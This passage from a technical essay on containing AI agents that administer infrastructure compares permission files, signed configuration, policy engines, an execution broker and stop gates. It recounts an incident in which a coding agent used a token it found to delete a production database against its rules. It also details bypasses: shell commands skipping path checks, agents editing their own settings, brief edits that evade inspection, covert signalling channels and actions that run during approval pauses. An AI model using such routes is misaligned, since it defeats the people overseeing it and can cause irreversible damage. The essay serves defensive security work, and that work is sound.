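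One day the relay is slow, and the build agent adds the line `{from: build, to: audit}`. The runtime reloads the file and starts delivering messages directly from build to audit. It still checks every message, but the rules now permit these, and the log has fewer entries.

The company could move the `messages` part to a file that the agent can't edit. But the agent's job includes changing images, so it could switch the relay to one that forwards messages without recording them. The relay's entry therefore has to move too, and then a person has to approve every update to the relay.

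A better arrangement gives the agent its own file but lets that file only remove links:

allowed links = links in the company's file ∩ links in the agent's file

The agent can disconnect a faulty service without waiting for anyone, but a link it adds has no effect until the company's file also contains it. Claude Code has an option that works this way for settings from a program that launches it. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* describes the option as a merge in which those settings can tighten the administrator's policy but not loosen it.

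### When the program reads the file

The effect of an edit depends on when the runtime reads the file.

If the runtime reads its permission file only at startup, an edit has no effect until the runtime restarts. This gives people time to notice the edit, unless the agent can restart the runtime itself, as a build agent often can. The file also may not show the rules in force, because the agent could edit it, restart the runtime and then restore the old text. The runtime would keep using the edited version.

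A runtime that reloads on change applies an edit within seconds, and restoring the file also restores the rule. Periodic inspection is a weak defense against such brief edits. If an inspector reads the file every *T* seconds and the extra link exists for *d* seconds at a random time, where *d* is smaller than *T*, the inspector sees the link with probability *d*/*T*. An inspector that reads the file every minute has a 5% chance of seeing a link that lasts three seconds.

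If the runtime reads the file at each request, an agent can relax the rule for a single message, but a person can also withdraw a permission and have the change apply to the next message. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered decisions supports this choice, provided that the agent can't write to the file. With any of the three options, the runtime should record what it loaded and when, in a log the agent can't access.

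A program can read settings both when it starts and while it runs. Cato Networks, a security company, writes that Claude Code checks for an organization's settings when it starts. An unofficial copy of Claude Code's documentation hosted on Mintlify describes settings that reload automatically when a file changes. If that is accurate, an agent's edits to its own settings may take effect without a new session.

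### Testing three coding agents against Anderson's requirements

In *Ring-0 by Default*, named after a processor's most privileged level, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited agent defenses against Anderson's three requirements and tested some of those defenses. They argue that a coding agent has become a kind of operating system, because it manages files, processes and network connections, but lacks an operating system's protections. Of 116 mechanisms in operating-system textbooks, they found 11 in agents in essentially the same form and judged 65 to be missing. They based most of these verdicts on documentation and argument, and their experiments covered 25 mechanisms.

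In the audit, rules written in the prompt fail all three requirements for a reference monitor. The model may ignore them, text it reads may override them, and nobody can verify their effect in advance. Checks outside the model do better, and a sandbox on the host machine meets all three requirements.

Li and colleagues ran Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI in fresh containers, all with the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol. They tested the default mode, a mode for edits, and a bypass mode. In some runs, a script issued the tool calls instead of the model, to show whether the program blocks an action regardless of what a model would do. In others, the model chose the actions, usually in five runs per condition.

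| Result | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool refuses to write outside the workspace in bypass mode | no | no | yes |
| Shell command can write there in bypass mode | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent can write its own settings file | in bypass mode | in bypass mode | in bypass and edits modes |
| Sub-agent can pass off its report as another sender's | no | yes | no |

The first two rows show incomplete mediation. Gemini CLI's file tool checked the path, but its shell did not. When the model made the choices, it wrote the forbidden file through the shell in all five runs, including four in which the file tool had already refused. Network access had a similar gap. The built-in web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the destination, but a shell command could reach an internal machine under all three programs. Blocking the build agent's messaging tool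 therefore doesn't block its messages if the agent also has a shell.

These results are narrower than the paper's summary suggests. Shell commands got past the path checks in bypass mode, but in the other two modes Codex CLI's sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt still worked. However, people run agents that administer infrastructure without approval prompts, as Grigorev did when he lost his database.

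All three agents could write their own settings, but Li and colleagues did not test whether the programs then adopted the change. The result still casts doubt on the audit's rating of hooks, which are programs that run when an agent calls a tool and can block the call. The audit counts hooks as tamperproof, but that is true only if the agent can't write to the place where the hook is defined. Anthropic says administrators can deliver hooks centrally, but hooks can also be defined in ordinary settings files, which the agents could write to.

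Some programs use a second model to approve or refuse the agent's actions. Li and colleagues tested the monitors in Claude Code and Codex CLI. When the monitor's reply was empty, malformed or missing, both programs blocked the action, though only after one to three minutes of retries. The monitors approved 44 of 45 harmless actions. These results are encouraging, but both monitors read the text of the action, which the agent wrote, and Codex CLI's monitor also reads the agent's justification. The agent therefore supplies much of the evidence used to judge it. Codex CLI also stores the verdict in a file that the agent can write to. The study did not test how easily an agent could get a monitor to approve a harmful action, so this remains unknown.

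A monitor of this kind also takes a lot of compute. Claude Code's monitor read between 30,000 and 180,000 tokens (pieces of text) for each action it judged, and Codex CLI's read about 6,000.

All three programs load notes from earlier sessions into the model's input as instructions, and notes in the user-level file are loaded in every project. If the build agent and the audit agent run the same program under the same user account, one can leave instructions for the other, even if the topology file forbids them to communicate. All three programs also accepted a forged entry in a saved session as a message from the user, so an agent that can write to another agent's saved sessions could forge instructions or an approval from the user.

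The evidence covers one model and specific versions of three programs, with no person at the keyboard. Each condition had only five runs, so even five identical results are statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. The scripted runs are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a model's choices.

### Settings that an administrator controls

The most direct way to keep agents from changing their own permissions is to move the file that overrides the others out of the workspace. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* ranks managed settings, which an organization deploys to its developers' machines, first, ahead of command-line options and the project's local file. Nothing at a lower level can override them, although in a few security-sensitive cases a stricter lower setting still applies. Managed settings can also limit which tool servers people may add, and PromptArmor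 notes that an empty list of permitted servers blocks them all. Codex has a similar file, `requirements.toml`.

This solves much of the problem for an ordinary coding agent, because any permissive settings it writes in its project folder can't override the organization's refusals. The drawbacks are mostly administrative, since somebody has to decide which permissions each team needs, and developers have to wait when that decision is wrong.

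An agent with administrator rights on the machine can probably still edit the managed settings file directly. Anthropic warns that managed settings on a developer's machine don't reach cloud sessions that Anthropic hosts, so those sessions need settings from the central console. Sessions that a company hosts itself also read the managed settings file in the runner image, the template for the machine on which the agent runs. If the build agent builds that image, it writes the file that is supposed to restrict it.

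eesel AI's *Claude Code admin controls*, a company guide, points out another limit. Managed settings apply to Claude Code itself and can't stop someone from using a modified or different program, or withdraw access that a key has already given.

### Read-only files and signatures

A read-only mount makes a folder visible inside a container, but the operating system blocks writes to it. The block applies to the shell as well as the file tool, so it closes the gap between tools that Li and colleagues found. The mount adds almost no runtime overhead.

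The inconvenience is greater if the policy is in the same folder as the code. Switching to another version of the code may fail because the version control system can't replace the protected file. The build agent also can't make its legitimate edits until the company separates them from the policy.

The orchestration file defines the mount, so an agent that can edit that file and restart its container can request a writable mount. An agent that can give commands to the container service on the host can start another container with write access to the same folder. A read-only mount therefore protects the folder well from an agent inside a container, but poorly from the agent that manages the containers.

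Signed configuration permits anyone to edit the file but makes the runtime reject edits that the right person hasn't signed. The network team signs each version with a private key, and the runtime checks the signature with the matching public key. To prevent an agent from bringing back an old, more permissive file with a valid signature, the signature should also cover a version number. The runtime loads file *f* with version *v* and signature *s* only if

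Verify(public key, (*v*, *f*), *s*) = true and *v* ≥ the last version loaded.

The private key, the public key, the runtime's program and the record of the last version must all be out of the agent's reach. An agent that can replace the public key can sign its own rules. The company also has to decide who signs. If a pipeline signs whatever someone merges, the signature proves only that a merge took place, and an agent that can merge can get anything signed.

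Li and colleagues recommend signatures and fixed versions for tool servers and for skills, which are packages of instructions that extend an agent. They want the program to check the signature and version each time it loads a server or skill, because a check at installation misses later changes. They found that servers and skills are currently installed without signatures.

### A policy engine in its own process

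A company can also keep the rules in a separate program, ideally under another account or on another machine, and have the agent's runtime query it before each action. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called FORGE. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which events may have influenced later ones. Before an action runs, FORGE evaluates the rules against the graph and the agent's identity.

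The rules are in Datalog, a logic language in which `:-` means "if". Two rules for the running example might be:

```
Deny(a) :- Sends(a, "build", "audit").
Deny(a) :- Writes(a, "topology"), not HasRole("network-team").
```

The first rule denies direct messages from the build agent to the audit agent, and the second denies changes to the topology file by anyone outside the network team. If any rule denies an action, FORGE blocks it, even if another rule allows it. The engine verifies the agent's credentials itself instead of relying on the runtime to report that the agent belongs to the network team.

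Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a group of five agents that assess the side effects of drugs. The agents needed a supervisor's approval before they could query a United States database of drug labels. They made 40 unauthorized queries in 15 trials when the rule was only in their prompts, and none with FORGE. All 15 answers were correct in both cases. The average run took 67.3 seconds with FORGE instead of 59.4, mainly because blocked agents asked for approval and tried again. In another test with 32 agents running at once, the monitor typically took 0.19 milliseconds per decision.

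Strict rules can lead to much more lost work. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant text to redirect an agent, FORGE reduced successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an old model, so a current model might find more permitted ways to finish a task.

Li and colleagues rate formal policy enforcement as meeting all three of Anderson's requirements. That rating is too generous for an administering agent, because FORGE's guarantee assumes complete mediation and accurate facts about each action. Palumbo and colleagues also exclude policies that let an agent modify the policy or otherwise compromise the enforcement system, so a company with an administering agent has to prevent such tampering by other means.

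FORGE makes its decisions outside the agent but enforces them inside the agent's runtime, using code wrapped around the functions that call tools and send web requests. It makes no guarantee about network connections that bypass those functions. A shell also creates a problem for the second rule, because the policy engine checks the command, but the command may start a script that writes to the topology file without its text showing this. The company therefore still needs an operating system control beneath the policy engine, or has to remove the agent's shell access.

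*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a similar monitor and also assumes that an attacker can't modify it. The paper explains how refusals can leak information. If the monitor refuses to let an agent read a file because of its permissions, the agent learns that the file exists and can pass that on in a harmless-looking message. Chinaei's monitor records each refusal and treats the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. In a small evaluation with a single agent, it stopped all three attacks, while a simpler monitor that tracked only returned data missed them all.

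The problem may be worse with two agents, because FORGE's decisions can depend on what other agents did earlier. If the build agent's actions can change whether the engine allows a particular request from the audit agent, the build agent can send one bit each time the audit agent tries that request, much as Lampson's programs did by opening and closing a file. The company can avoid this by making the audit agent's permissions independent of the build agent's history, but then it can't write rules that track information from one agent to the other. It can also limit what refusals reveal by leaving out the reason, but FORGE gives reasons because they help an agent correct its request and finish the task.

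## Who holds the write credentials: the PocketOS deletion and an execution broker

A policy engine wrapped around an agent's tools can't stop a request that the agent sends by another route with a credential it has found. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS sent such a request and deleted the company's production database. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records.

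Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, described the sequence the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it found a credential that didn't match. To fix this, it set out to delete a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's software and data. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. A single request then deleted the production volume in nine seconds, along with, as far as Crane could tell, all its backups.

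The agent's instructions told it not to run destructive commands on the code repository unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its rules. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model that explains itself afterwards is writing new text. The rule's failure is easier to interpret, because the rule existed only in the prompt, and Li and colleagues' audit had found that prompt rules meet none of Anderson's requirements. A newer model doesn't remove the problem. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports a similar loss in July, when Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one.

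### What the token allowed

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service. He writes that Railway never warned him the token could also delete volumes, and that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource.

Railway disputes part of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the token had account scope, the widest available, and that Railway also offered narrower ones. He concedes that the creation process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route produced too powerful a token. According to Railway's *Public API*, selecting "No workspace" creates an account token. The label probably added to the confusion because it sounds like a restriction.

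| Token | What it reaches | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can reach | Yes |
| Workspace | One workspace | Yes, if production is in that workspace |
| Project, for staging | One environment of one project | No |
| Project, for production | One environment of one project | Probably, since Railway lists no limit by operation |

Crane was therefore wrong that tokens couldn't be limited to one environment, but apparently right that they couldn't be limited to certain operations. The lack of operation limits matters more here because customers' web addresses normally lead to production. Even a careful user who made the narrowest token for that job would probably have stored one that could delete the database.

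Railway's API is an enforcement point, and in a narrow sense it worked. It checked the token, found that the token permitted the deletion, and carried out the request. But the policy it enforced allowed far more than anyone at PocketOS had intended.

### A safeguard on one path

Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of loss in its dashboard, where it waited 48 hours after someone deleted a volume before removing the data. The dashboard and outside programs use the same API, but according to a Railway reply in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, the dashboard's deletions went through a route with a grace period, while the agent called an operation without one.

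Railway's staff knew about the difference. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how a customer had deleted the wrong database volume with the same operation eleven days earlier. An employee answered that the API bypassed the safeguard and the deletion was permanent. The customer appears to have made that mistake without an agent.

Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent the Saturday helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. On April 27 he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab confirms that PocketOS has all its data back. He writes that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the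 dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster-recovery copies at another site. He doesn't say which copy the recovered data came from, so other customers can't tell how much they could rely on a similar recovery.

Railway then changed the API to wait 48 hours too, and delayed the deletion of backups. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) attributes the change to this incident. The delay seems hard to override. In August, an automated Railway reply in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) told a customer that even staff can't shorten it. A confirmation prompt would give less protection, because an agent can often confirm the deletion itself.

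The delay doesn't cover everything. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume, which is a different operation from deleting it, deletes all its backups. Delays also help only with damage that people can undo, and nobody can take back a message the build agent has already sent to the audit agent.

Railway also has safer routes intended for agents. One is a tool server with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab writes that an agent can't "go rogue" through it. Even if that is true, the PocketOS agent could bypass the server because a token on the disk worked directly against the API. Moving agents to the recommended route may still leave credentials on the disk. Railway tells agents in its guide to use the command-line tool when they run on a user's own machine, and that tool stores its login session on the machine's disk.

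The same gap reappeared in a later feature. In August, Railway (2026) introduced access groups, which limit the projects that each member of a workspace can see. Railway's *Access groups* explains that the limits apply in the dashboard, the API and the agent tools when a person signs in. A workspace token belongs to no group, so it still reaches every project. Railway documents this and advises customers to treat such a token as equivalent to administrator access. An agent that reads a workspace token from a file on a laptop can therefore bypass the limits, even if the company has assigned all its staff to groups.

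### Standing and short-lived credentials

The token was a standing credential, which stays valid between tasks so its holder can use it at any time. If someone needs a token for only one minute a week, an agent that finds it can still use it during the other 10,079.

A short-lived credential expires soon after the task it was issued for, so an agent that finds it the next day can't use it. A short lifetime also reduces the harm from a credential with too many permissions, though the deletion at PocketOS took an agent only nine seconds.

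Making credentials expire doesn't control who may obtain new ones. If the build agent can request one at any time, its right to make the request is itself a standing credential. Another component has to decide which requests to grant, and it should see the exact change first.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) gives both jobs to services outside the agent. The agent can read the infrastructure and propose changes, but it holds no credential that can change production. An admission service, the Sovereign Assurance Boundary, evaluates each proposal and signs a certificate if it approves. The broker checks the certificate just before the change, obtains a short-lived credential, and makes the change itself. Wu and colleagues' single-use grant has a similar purpose, but He and Yu also specify how the cloud platform must block changes made by other routes.

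### A firewall change, step by step

In the running example, suppose the company moves the relay from 10.0.3.5 to 10.0.3.6. The audit agent's firewall has to admit the new address, and the build agent proposes the change. If the admission service approves it, the certificate contains a contract like this:

- operation: add an incoming firewall rule
- target: the audit agent's security group
- parameters: port 443, from 10.0.3.6 only
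- constraints: no other port or address
- risk level: high

The certificate also contains an identifier, the state of the network at approval, a period of validity (say 14:00 to 14:10), the policy version (12), a revocation number (7), and a nonce, which is a value that the broker accepts only once. The admission service signs all of this. At 14:03 the build agent sends the broker the certificate and a request to carry out the change. The broker goes ahead only if every part of this expression is true:

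signature ∧ match ∧ time ∧ policy ∧ revocation ∧ drift ∧ replay ∧ scope

| Check | What has to hold | What would make it fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The admission service signed this exact certificate | The build agent edits the address in the certificate |
| Contract match | The request has the contract's operation, target and parameters | The build agent asks to admit its own subnet, 10.0.1.0/24 |
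| Validity | The request falls within the period | The request arrives at 14:12 |
| Policy version | The certificate's version is the current one | The network team has published version 13 |
| Revocation | The certificate's number is the current one | Security staff have raised the number to 8 |
| Drift | The live network is close enough to the approved state | Someone has changed the firewall since approval |
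| Replay | Nobody has used this identifier and nonce before | The agent sends the same request twice |
| Scope | Something on the path can enforce every limit in the contract | Nothing can check the address and port |

The broker checks for revocation by comparing one number for the whole system. Raising that number cancels every outstanding certificate, so security staff can stop all pending changes at once without listing them, but every harmless change waiting at that moment then needs a new approval. If the broker can't obtain the current number, it refuses the request.

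The drift check depends on which facts the company chooses to compare. Suppose the build agent gets its approval and then assigns 10.0.3.6 to one of its own servers before the relay moves. The firewall hasn't changed, so a check of the firewall alone would pass, and the approved rule would let the build agent contact the audit agent directly. The check must also cover which machine has the address. In He and Yu's terms, a projection function selects the relevant facts, and someone has to write a suitable one for each kind of change.

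The prototype's strict comparison tolerated no differences, so it rejected every request whose target had changed in the background, even if only a description or tag was different. These rejections made up 4.2% of requests in the simulated workload. Strict comparison also creates a small channel like the one in FORGE, because a build agent that can edit a compared tag can control whether the audit agent's request succeeds.

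The scope check is needed because AWS permissions can't always express a contract exactly. They can limit a credential to adding incoming rules to one security group, but He and Yu warn that the permissions may not be able to limit the port or the addresses. The broker therefore sends the change through a proxy, which compares the request with the contract before forwarding it to AWS. If there is no proxy and AWS can't enforce the limit, the broker refuses to issue a credential.

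Before obtaining the credential, the broker reserves the nonce in a database that rejects duplicates, so two simultaneous requests can't both succeed. It then requests a session from AWS's Security Token Service that can only add incoming rules to the audit agent's security group. The proxy makes the change with that session, and the broker signs a record of the outcome. If the broker crashes and can't determine whether the change happened, it treats the certificate as used, and the build agent has to propose the change again.

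### What the platform has to refuse

None of these checks would have helped PocketOS if the token in the file had still worked. He and Yu acknowledge this and list what a company has to configure on each platform.

| Requirement | AWS | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can't make changes | Permissions boundaries exclude changes to production | Agents' service accounts can read and propose but have no write rights on protected objects |
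| Only the broker can | Service control policies refuse high-risk changes except from the broker or sessions carrying its tags | Only the broker's service account can write in protected namespaces |
| The broker uses limited credentials | It alone may take on the roles that make changes, for short sessions with narrower permissions | It requests short-lived tokens after checking the certificate |
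| Something checks the details | A proxy that the broker controls | An admission webhook that looks for the certificate's identifier and nonce, and a check by the broker |

On AWS, the company also has to keep agents away from the management account and service-linked roles, which service control policies don't cover.

Kubernetes doesn't fit the description as easily. The broker can't be the only writer, because controllers create pods under their own identities. The company has to exempt the controllers and then make sure that agents can't direct them by changing an unprotected object. Deletions also need special treatment, because the prototype's webhook reads the certificate's details from annotations on the object, and a request to delete a network policy contains no new object to annotate. He and Yu allow for "equivalent" data from elsewhere in the request but don't explain how it would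 get there.

PocketOS couldn't have reproduced the AWS arrangement with the token types Railway lists, because those types limit what a token can reach and the API accepts any valid token. A broker could have held one token, but PocketOS would have had to find and delete every other powerful token and prevent anyone from making new ones. At least a deleted Railway token stops working immediately.

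An agent with read access may also find credentials. The PocketOS agent only had to read a file to gain the ability to delete a database. A company that gives agents broad read access for planning, as He and Yu do, has to keep secrets out of everything those agents can read, including build logs, old configuration files and Terraform state.

### The theorem and its assumptions

He and Yu state the guarantee as a theorem. An untrusted agent can't cause a change in production unless the change matches a valid certificate that nobody has revoked or used before, the live state is still within the permitted drift, and something on the path can enforce the required limits. The theorem assumes that:

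- no agent, nor the program that runs it, holds a standing credential that can change production;
- the platform accepts changes only from the broker and the sessions it creates;
- the broker, the admission service's signing key, the revocation service, the broker's records and the platform's own access control all work correctly;
- the platform or a mandatory proxy really enforces each limit that the scope check reports as enforceable;
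- emergency credentials are separate from the agents.

The proof is by contradiction. It assumes that an agent has caused a forbidden change and goes through five ways this might have happened. In four of them, a check on the request fails, for example because a certificate is replayed or doesn't match. The broker then issues no credential, so the agent can't have made the change through the broker.

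The remaining case is an agent that goes directly to the platform. For this case, He and Yu assume that the platform rejects every identity except the broker's and that the agent has no credential of its own, so they assume complete mediation here rather than prove it. The reasoning is valid and they state the assumptions openly, but most of the difficulty is in making sure the agent has no credential. A forgotten token with write access makes that assumption false, even if no agent has found the token yet.

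The theorem is still useful as a guide to what an administrator should check. A company that wants to rely on the broker has to list every identity that could change production and show that the platform refuses all of them except the broker's. An administering agent makes this list hard to keep current, because it creates identities as part of its job. If the broker approves a role for a new service, and that role can edit the audit agent's firewall, the platform accepts changes from an identity outside the broker. The service control policy has to refuse that role too, no matter how it was created.

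### What the tests measured

He and Yu built a prototype in about 4,200 lines of Go and ran it on AWS. They timed 5,000 Kubernetes changes and 5,000 AWS firewall changes, one request at a time, after 100 warm-up runs. The broker added a median of 28.2 milliseconds to a Kubernetes change and 136.9 milliseconds to a firewall change.

| Step | Kubernetes (ms) | AWS (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature, parsing and contract match | 0.25 | 0.28 |
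| Reserving the nonce | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Checking for drift | 12.10 | 85.30 |
| Issuing the credential | 12.10 | 46.70 |
| Writing the record | 0.55 | 1.42 |
| Total | 28.20 | 136.90 |

The broker spends most of the time querying the platform, and the cryptography takes almost none. These delays hardly matter for infrastructure changes. If a Terraform plan led to 50 firewall changes one after another, the broker would add about seven seconds. The measurements exclude the time the admission service takes to evaluate a proposal, which could be far longer, especially if a person has to approve it.

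The figures for issuing AWS credentials don't agree. Two tables give a median of 46.7 milliseconds, but the text gives 105.2, and the conclusion puts the total overhead on AWS at 195 milliseconds. Replacing 46.7 with 105.2 in the breakdown gives a total of 195.4, so the figures in the text and conclusion probably come from an earlier set of measurements. The difference wouldn't change the decision to use a broker, but it suggests that nobody checked the paper's numbers against each other before publication.

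To test security, He and Yu ran nine scenarios with 1,000 cases each. In eight of them, they sent the broker requests with no valid certificate, a mismatched contract, a used nonce, an outdated policy version, an old revocation number, a malformed certificate, a changed subnet or forbidden parameters. In the ninth, they cut the broker off from the revocation service. No forbidden change got through in the 9,000 cases. They also crashed the broker 25 times before it called the platform and 25 times during or after the call, and found no duplicate changes.

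These results show that the code does what its design specifies in the cases its designers thought of. Repeating a fixed check 1,000 times adds little evidence. No live agent tried to get past the broker, and the scenarios don't include an attempt to call AWS or Kubernetes directly with a stray credential, although He and Yu list that threat first. The PocketOS agent's method therefore remains untested against this design. They also report no test in which someone steals a newly issued session and tries it on another resource. An informative experiment would give a strong agent a task that the broker refuses, hide a few old tokens in the environment, and check whether any change reaches production.

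Revocation took 5.2 seconds at most and 2.6 on average, because the broker fetches the current revocation number every five seconds. That is quick enough for a person who has noticed a problem with an approved change, but an agent that sends its request immediately will usually act before the revocation takes effect.

### A point of failure that holds all the keys

If agents can make changes only through the broker, a broker outage blocks all their changes, possibly including the one needed to end the outage. The prototype runs three copies of the broker, which protects against the loss of one machine but not against a faulty update to all three or a failure of their shared database.

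A compromised broker is worse than an unavailable one because it holds the standing power to change production that the agents lack, along with the right to take on every powerful role. At 4,200 lines, the program is small enough for people to examine closely, unlike GCOS III. But the trusted computing base also includes PostgreSQL (the database), the admission service, the revocation service, the proxy and the access control of AWS or Kubernetes. If the build agent deploys any of these, or administers the machines they run on, it has a control path to the credentials that He and Yu took away from it. The broker therefore has to be outside the infrastructure the agent administers, and people have to update it by another route.

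AWS sets the minimum length of these sessions at 900 seconds. A firewall change takes less than a second, so the credential remains valid for nearly 15 minutes after it is needed, and raising the revocation number doesn't cancel an existing session. In the example, someone who stole the session could add a rule admitting the build agent's subnet, because the session's own permissions limit the action and the security group but perhaps not the address. He and Yu reply that the proxy and conditions on the AWS side limit such reuse. This is a good answer if AWS accepts the session only when the request arrives through the proxy's own network connection; otherwise, whoever holds the session can skip the proxy. The prototype's Kubernetes tokens supposedly last 60 seconds, which is hard to explain because Kubernetes normally refuses to issue service account tokens for less than ten minutes.

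Emergencies require break-glass access, a route for humans that skips normal approval and leaves its own log. In He and Yu's design, a certified operator can sign an override, which the broker verifies and carries out. That works when the revocation service is down, but if the broker itself is down, the operator needs an identity that the platform accepts without it. That identity is a standing credential, probably a very powerful one. The theorem excludes it by assuming that agents can't get it, but PocketOS could have assumed the same about its token the day before the deletion. The assumption is believable if the emergency credential is kept on a hardware device in a locked cabinet, but not if it's in a password file on an engineer's laptop.

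The broker also can't judge whether an approved change is wise. If the admission service certifies a rule that lets the build agent reach the audit agent, the broker will carry it out, with a correct signature on the record. He and Yu leave that judgement to the admission service and don't assume its individual validators are free of errors or bias. Each certificate covers only one change, so two reasonable changes could together open a path through a maintenance server. To catch this, the admission service has to run a network proof on the combined result before it signs the second certificate.

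## Enforcement in the host, the hypervisor or the network card

A broker can control who changes the audit agent's firewall, but a program or device still has to apply the firewall's rules to each connection. An agent that administers the place where that program or device runs can switch it off. The table lists five such places, from closest to the agent to furthest away. A hypervisor is the program that runs virtual machines on a physical machine.

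| Where the check runs | What it can read | What an agent needs to change it | Agents it can still constrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | Tool names, arguments, whole messages | A shell, or write access to its own program or settings | Agents that have neither |
| A sidecar proxy, a separate program beside the agent | Whole messages, if it can decrypt them | Rights over the agent's deployment or the network settings they share | Agents that deploy other things |
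| The host kernel | System calls, processes, addresses | Root on the machine, or the right to start privileged containers | Agents in ordinary containers |
| The hypervisor or cloud network | Addresses, ports, unencrypted bytes | Rights over firewalls in the cloud account | Agents with root in a virtual machine |
| A network card with its own processor | Addresses, ports, unencrypted bytes | Access to the card's management interface or software | Agents with root on a physical machine |

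*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sidecar for every agent. The sidecar would check each message and outside request against rules that people maintain where the agents can't reach them, then allow it, redact it, deny it or ask the user. This reference design is untested. It suits agents that don't run infrastructure, but a build agent that deploys the audit agent also deploys the audit agent's sidecar, and could leave it out.

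Checks in the host kernel don't depend on how the agent's program is built. *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Linux reference monitor that limits which files and other assets an agent may use. A language model may suggest the limits, but a person makes the final choice and the kernel enforces it. An agent with root on the machine could still remove the monitor.

### What agent frameworks' stop controls enforce

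Agent frameworks usually put their checks in the agent's own process. They let people require approval before an action, cancel a run or set a time limit. People who use these controls expect nothing risky to happen while a run is paused or after it has stopped. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used open-source frameworks and found that none fully met that expectation.

The most serious failure involves actions that run in parallel. Suppose the build agent decides in one turn to change the audit agent's firewall and restart the relay. The firewall change triggers a request for approval, so the framework pauses that change but lets the restart continue. The relay restarts while the person is still reading the request, and rejecting the request can't undo the restart.

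Khan found this failure in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, including LangGraph, Microsoft's Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for human feedback only after a tool has run. Cancellation failed in all six, since each let some action finish after reporting that the run had stopped. LangGraph's Python and JavaScript versions also repeated an earlier action when the run resumed after an approval.

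In a test of 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions in the same step as an approval request but on other branches ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions that followed the request on its own branch did, and neither did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps. A developer can therefore avoid this failure by putting an approval directly before every risky action, instead of relying on one pause to stop the whole run.

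Khan then had four language models choose the actions, running each model 300 times across three tasks likely to cause the problem. A risky action took place during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs.

| Model | Runs in which the action took place during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 of 300 |

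Whenever a model requested the risky action together with another one, the risky action went ahead. The test's design nearly guaranteed this, because it put the approval on one branch and the risky action on another. How often models combine requests this way is more informative, and it depends heavily on the task. In a customer service benchmark, none of 71 batches containing a risky action combined it with a harmless lookup, although GPT-4o put several risky actions together in nine. When the task had two independent steps, such as deploying software and notifying people, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Infrastructure work has many steps like these. Newer models may behave differently, but the frameworks would still not stop the second action.

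### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a small program that runs separately from the framework. A wrapper around each tool submits the proposed action to the gate and performs it only if the gate answers "release". The gate goes through these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action in this run, refuse.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
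4. If the action needs approval, hold it.
5. Otherwise, release it.

In the example, the company requires approval for both the firewall change and the relay restart. The framework can still start them in parallel, but the gate holds both. If a person rejects the restart, the gate also refuses any later attempt at it in the same run. Each decision needs a code computed with a secret key, so an agent that can reach the gate can't approve its own action unless it also finds the key.

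When Khan sent the risky actions from the 1,200 runs through the gate, none took place during the pause. The gate typically added 53 microseconds to an action, or roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds when it saved its decision to disk first. Both delays are negligible compared with the time a person takes to approve an action.

These results hold only for actions that go through the gate. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, that tool runs unchecked and no error appears. Khan therefore tested two ways of using the operating system to force network traffic through the gate.

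The first is a network namespace, a separate set of network interfaces and routes that Linux gives to a group of processes. Khan ran the gate and the tools in a namespace whose only interface connects programs inside it. A tool could reach the gate, but attempts to connect elsewhere failed because there was no route. The five Python frameworks passed their tests in this setup.

The second uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel. Khan attached four of them to a group of processes. They cover opening a connection and sending a message without one, each for both versions of the internet protocol. For a process *p*, a destination *d* and a controlled group *G*, the rule is:

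allowed(*p*, *d*) = (*p* is not in *G*) or (*d* is the gate's address)

This needs no separate namespace, and the rule is short enough for anyone to check. The company has to stop agents from moving a process out of *G*, unloading the four programs or taking over the gate's address, because any of these would get around the rule. The first two normally require root on the machine.

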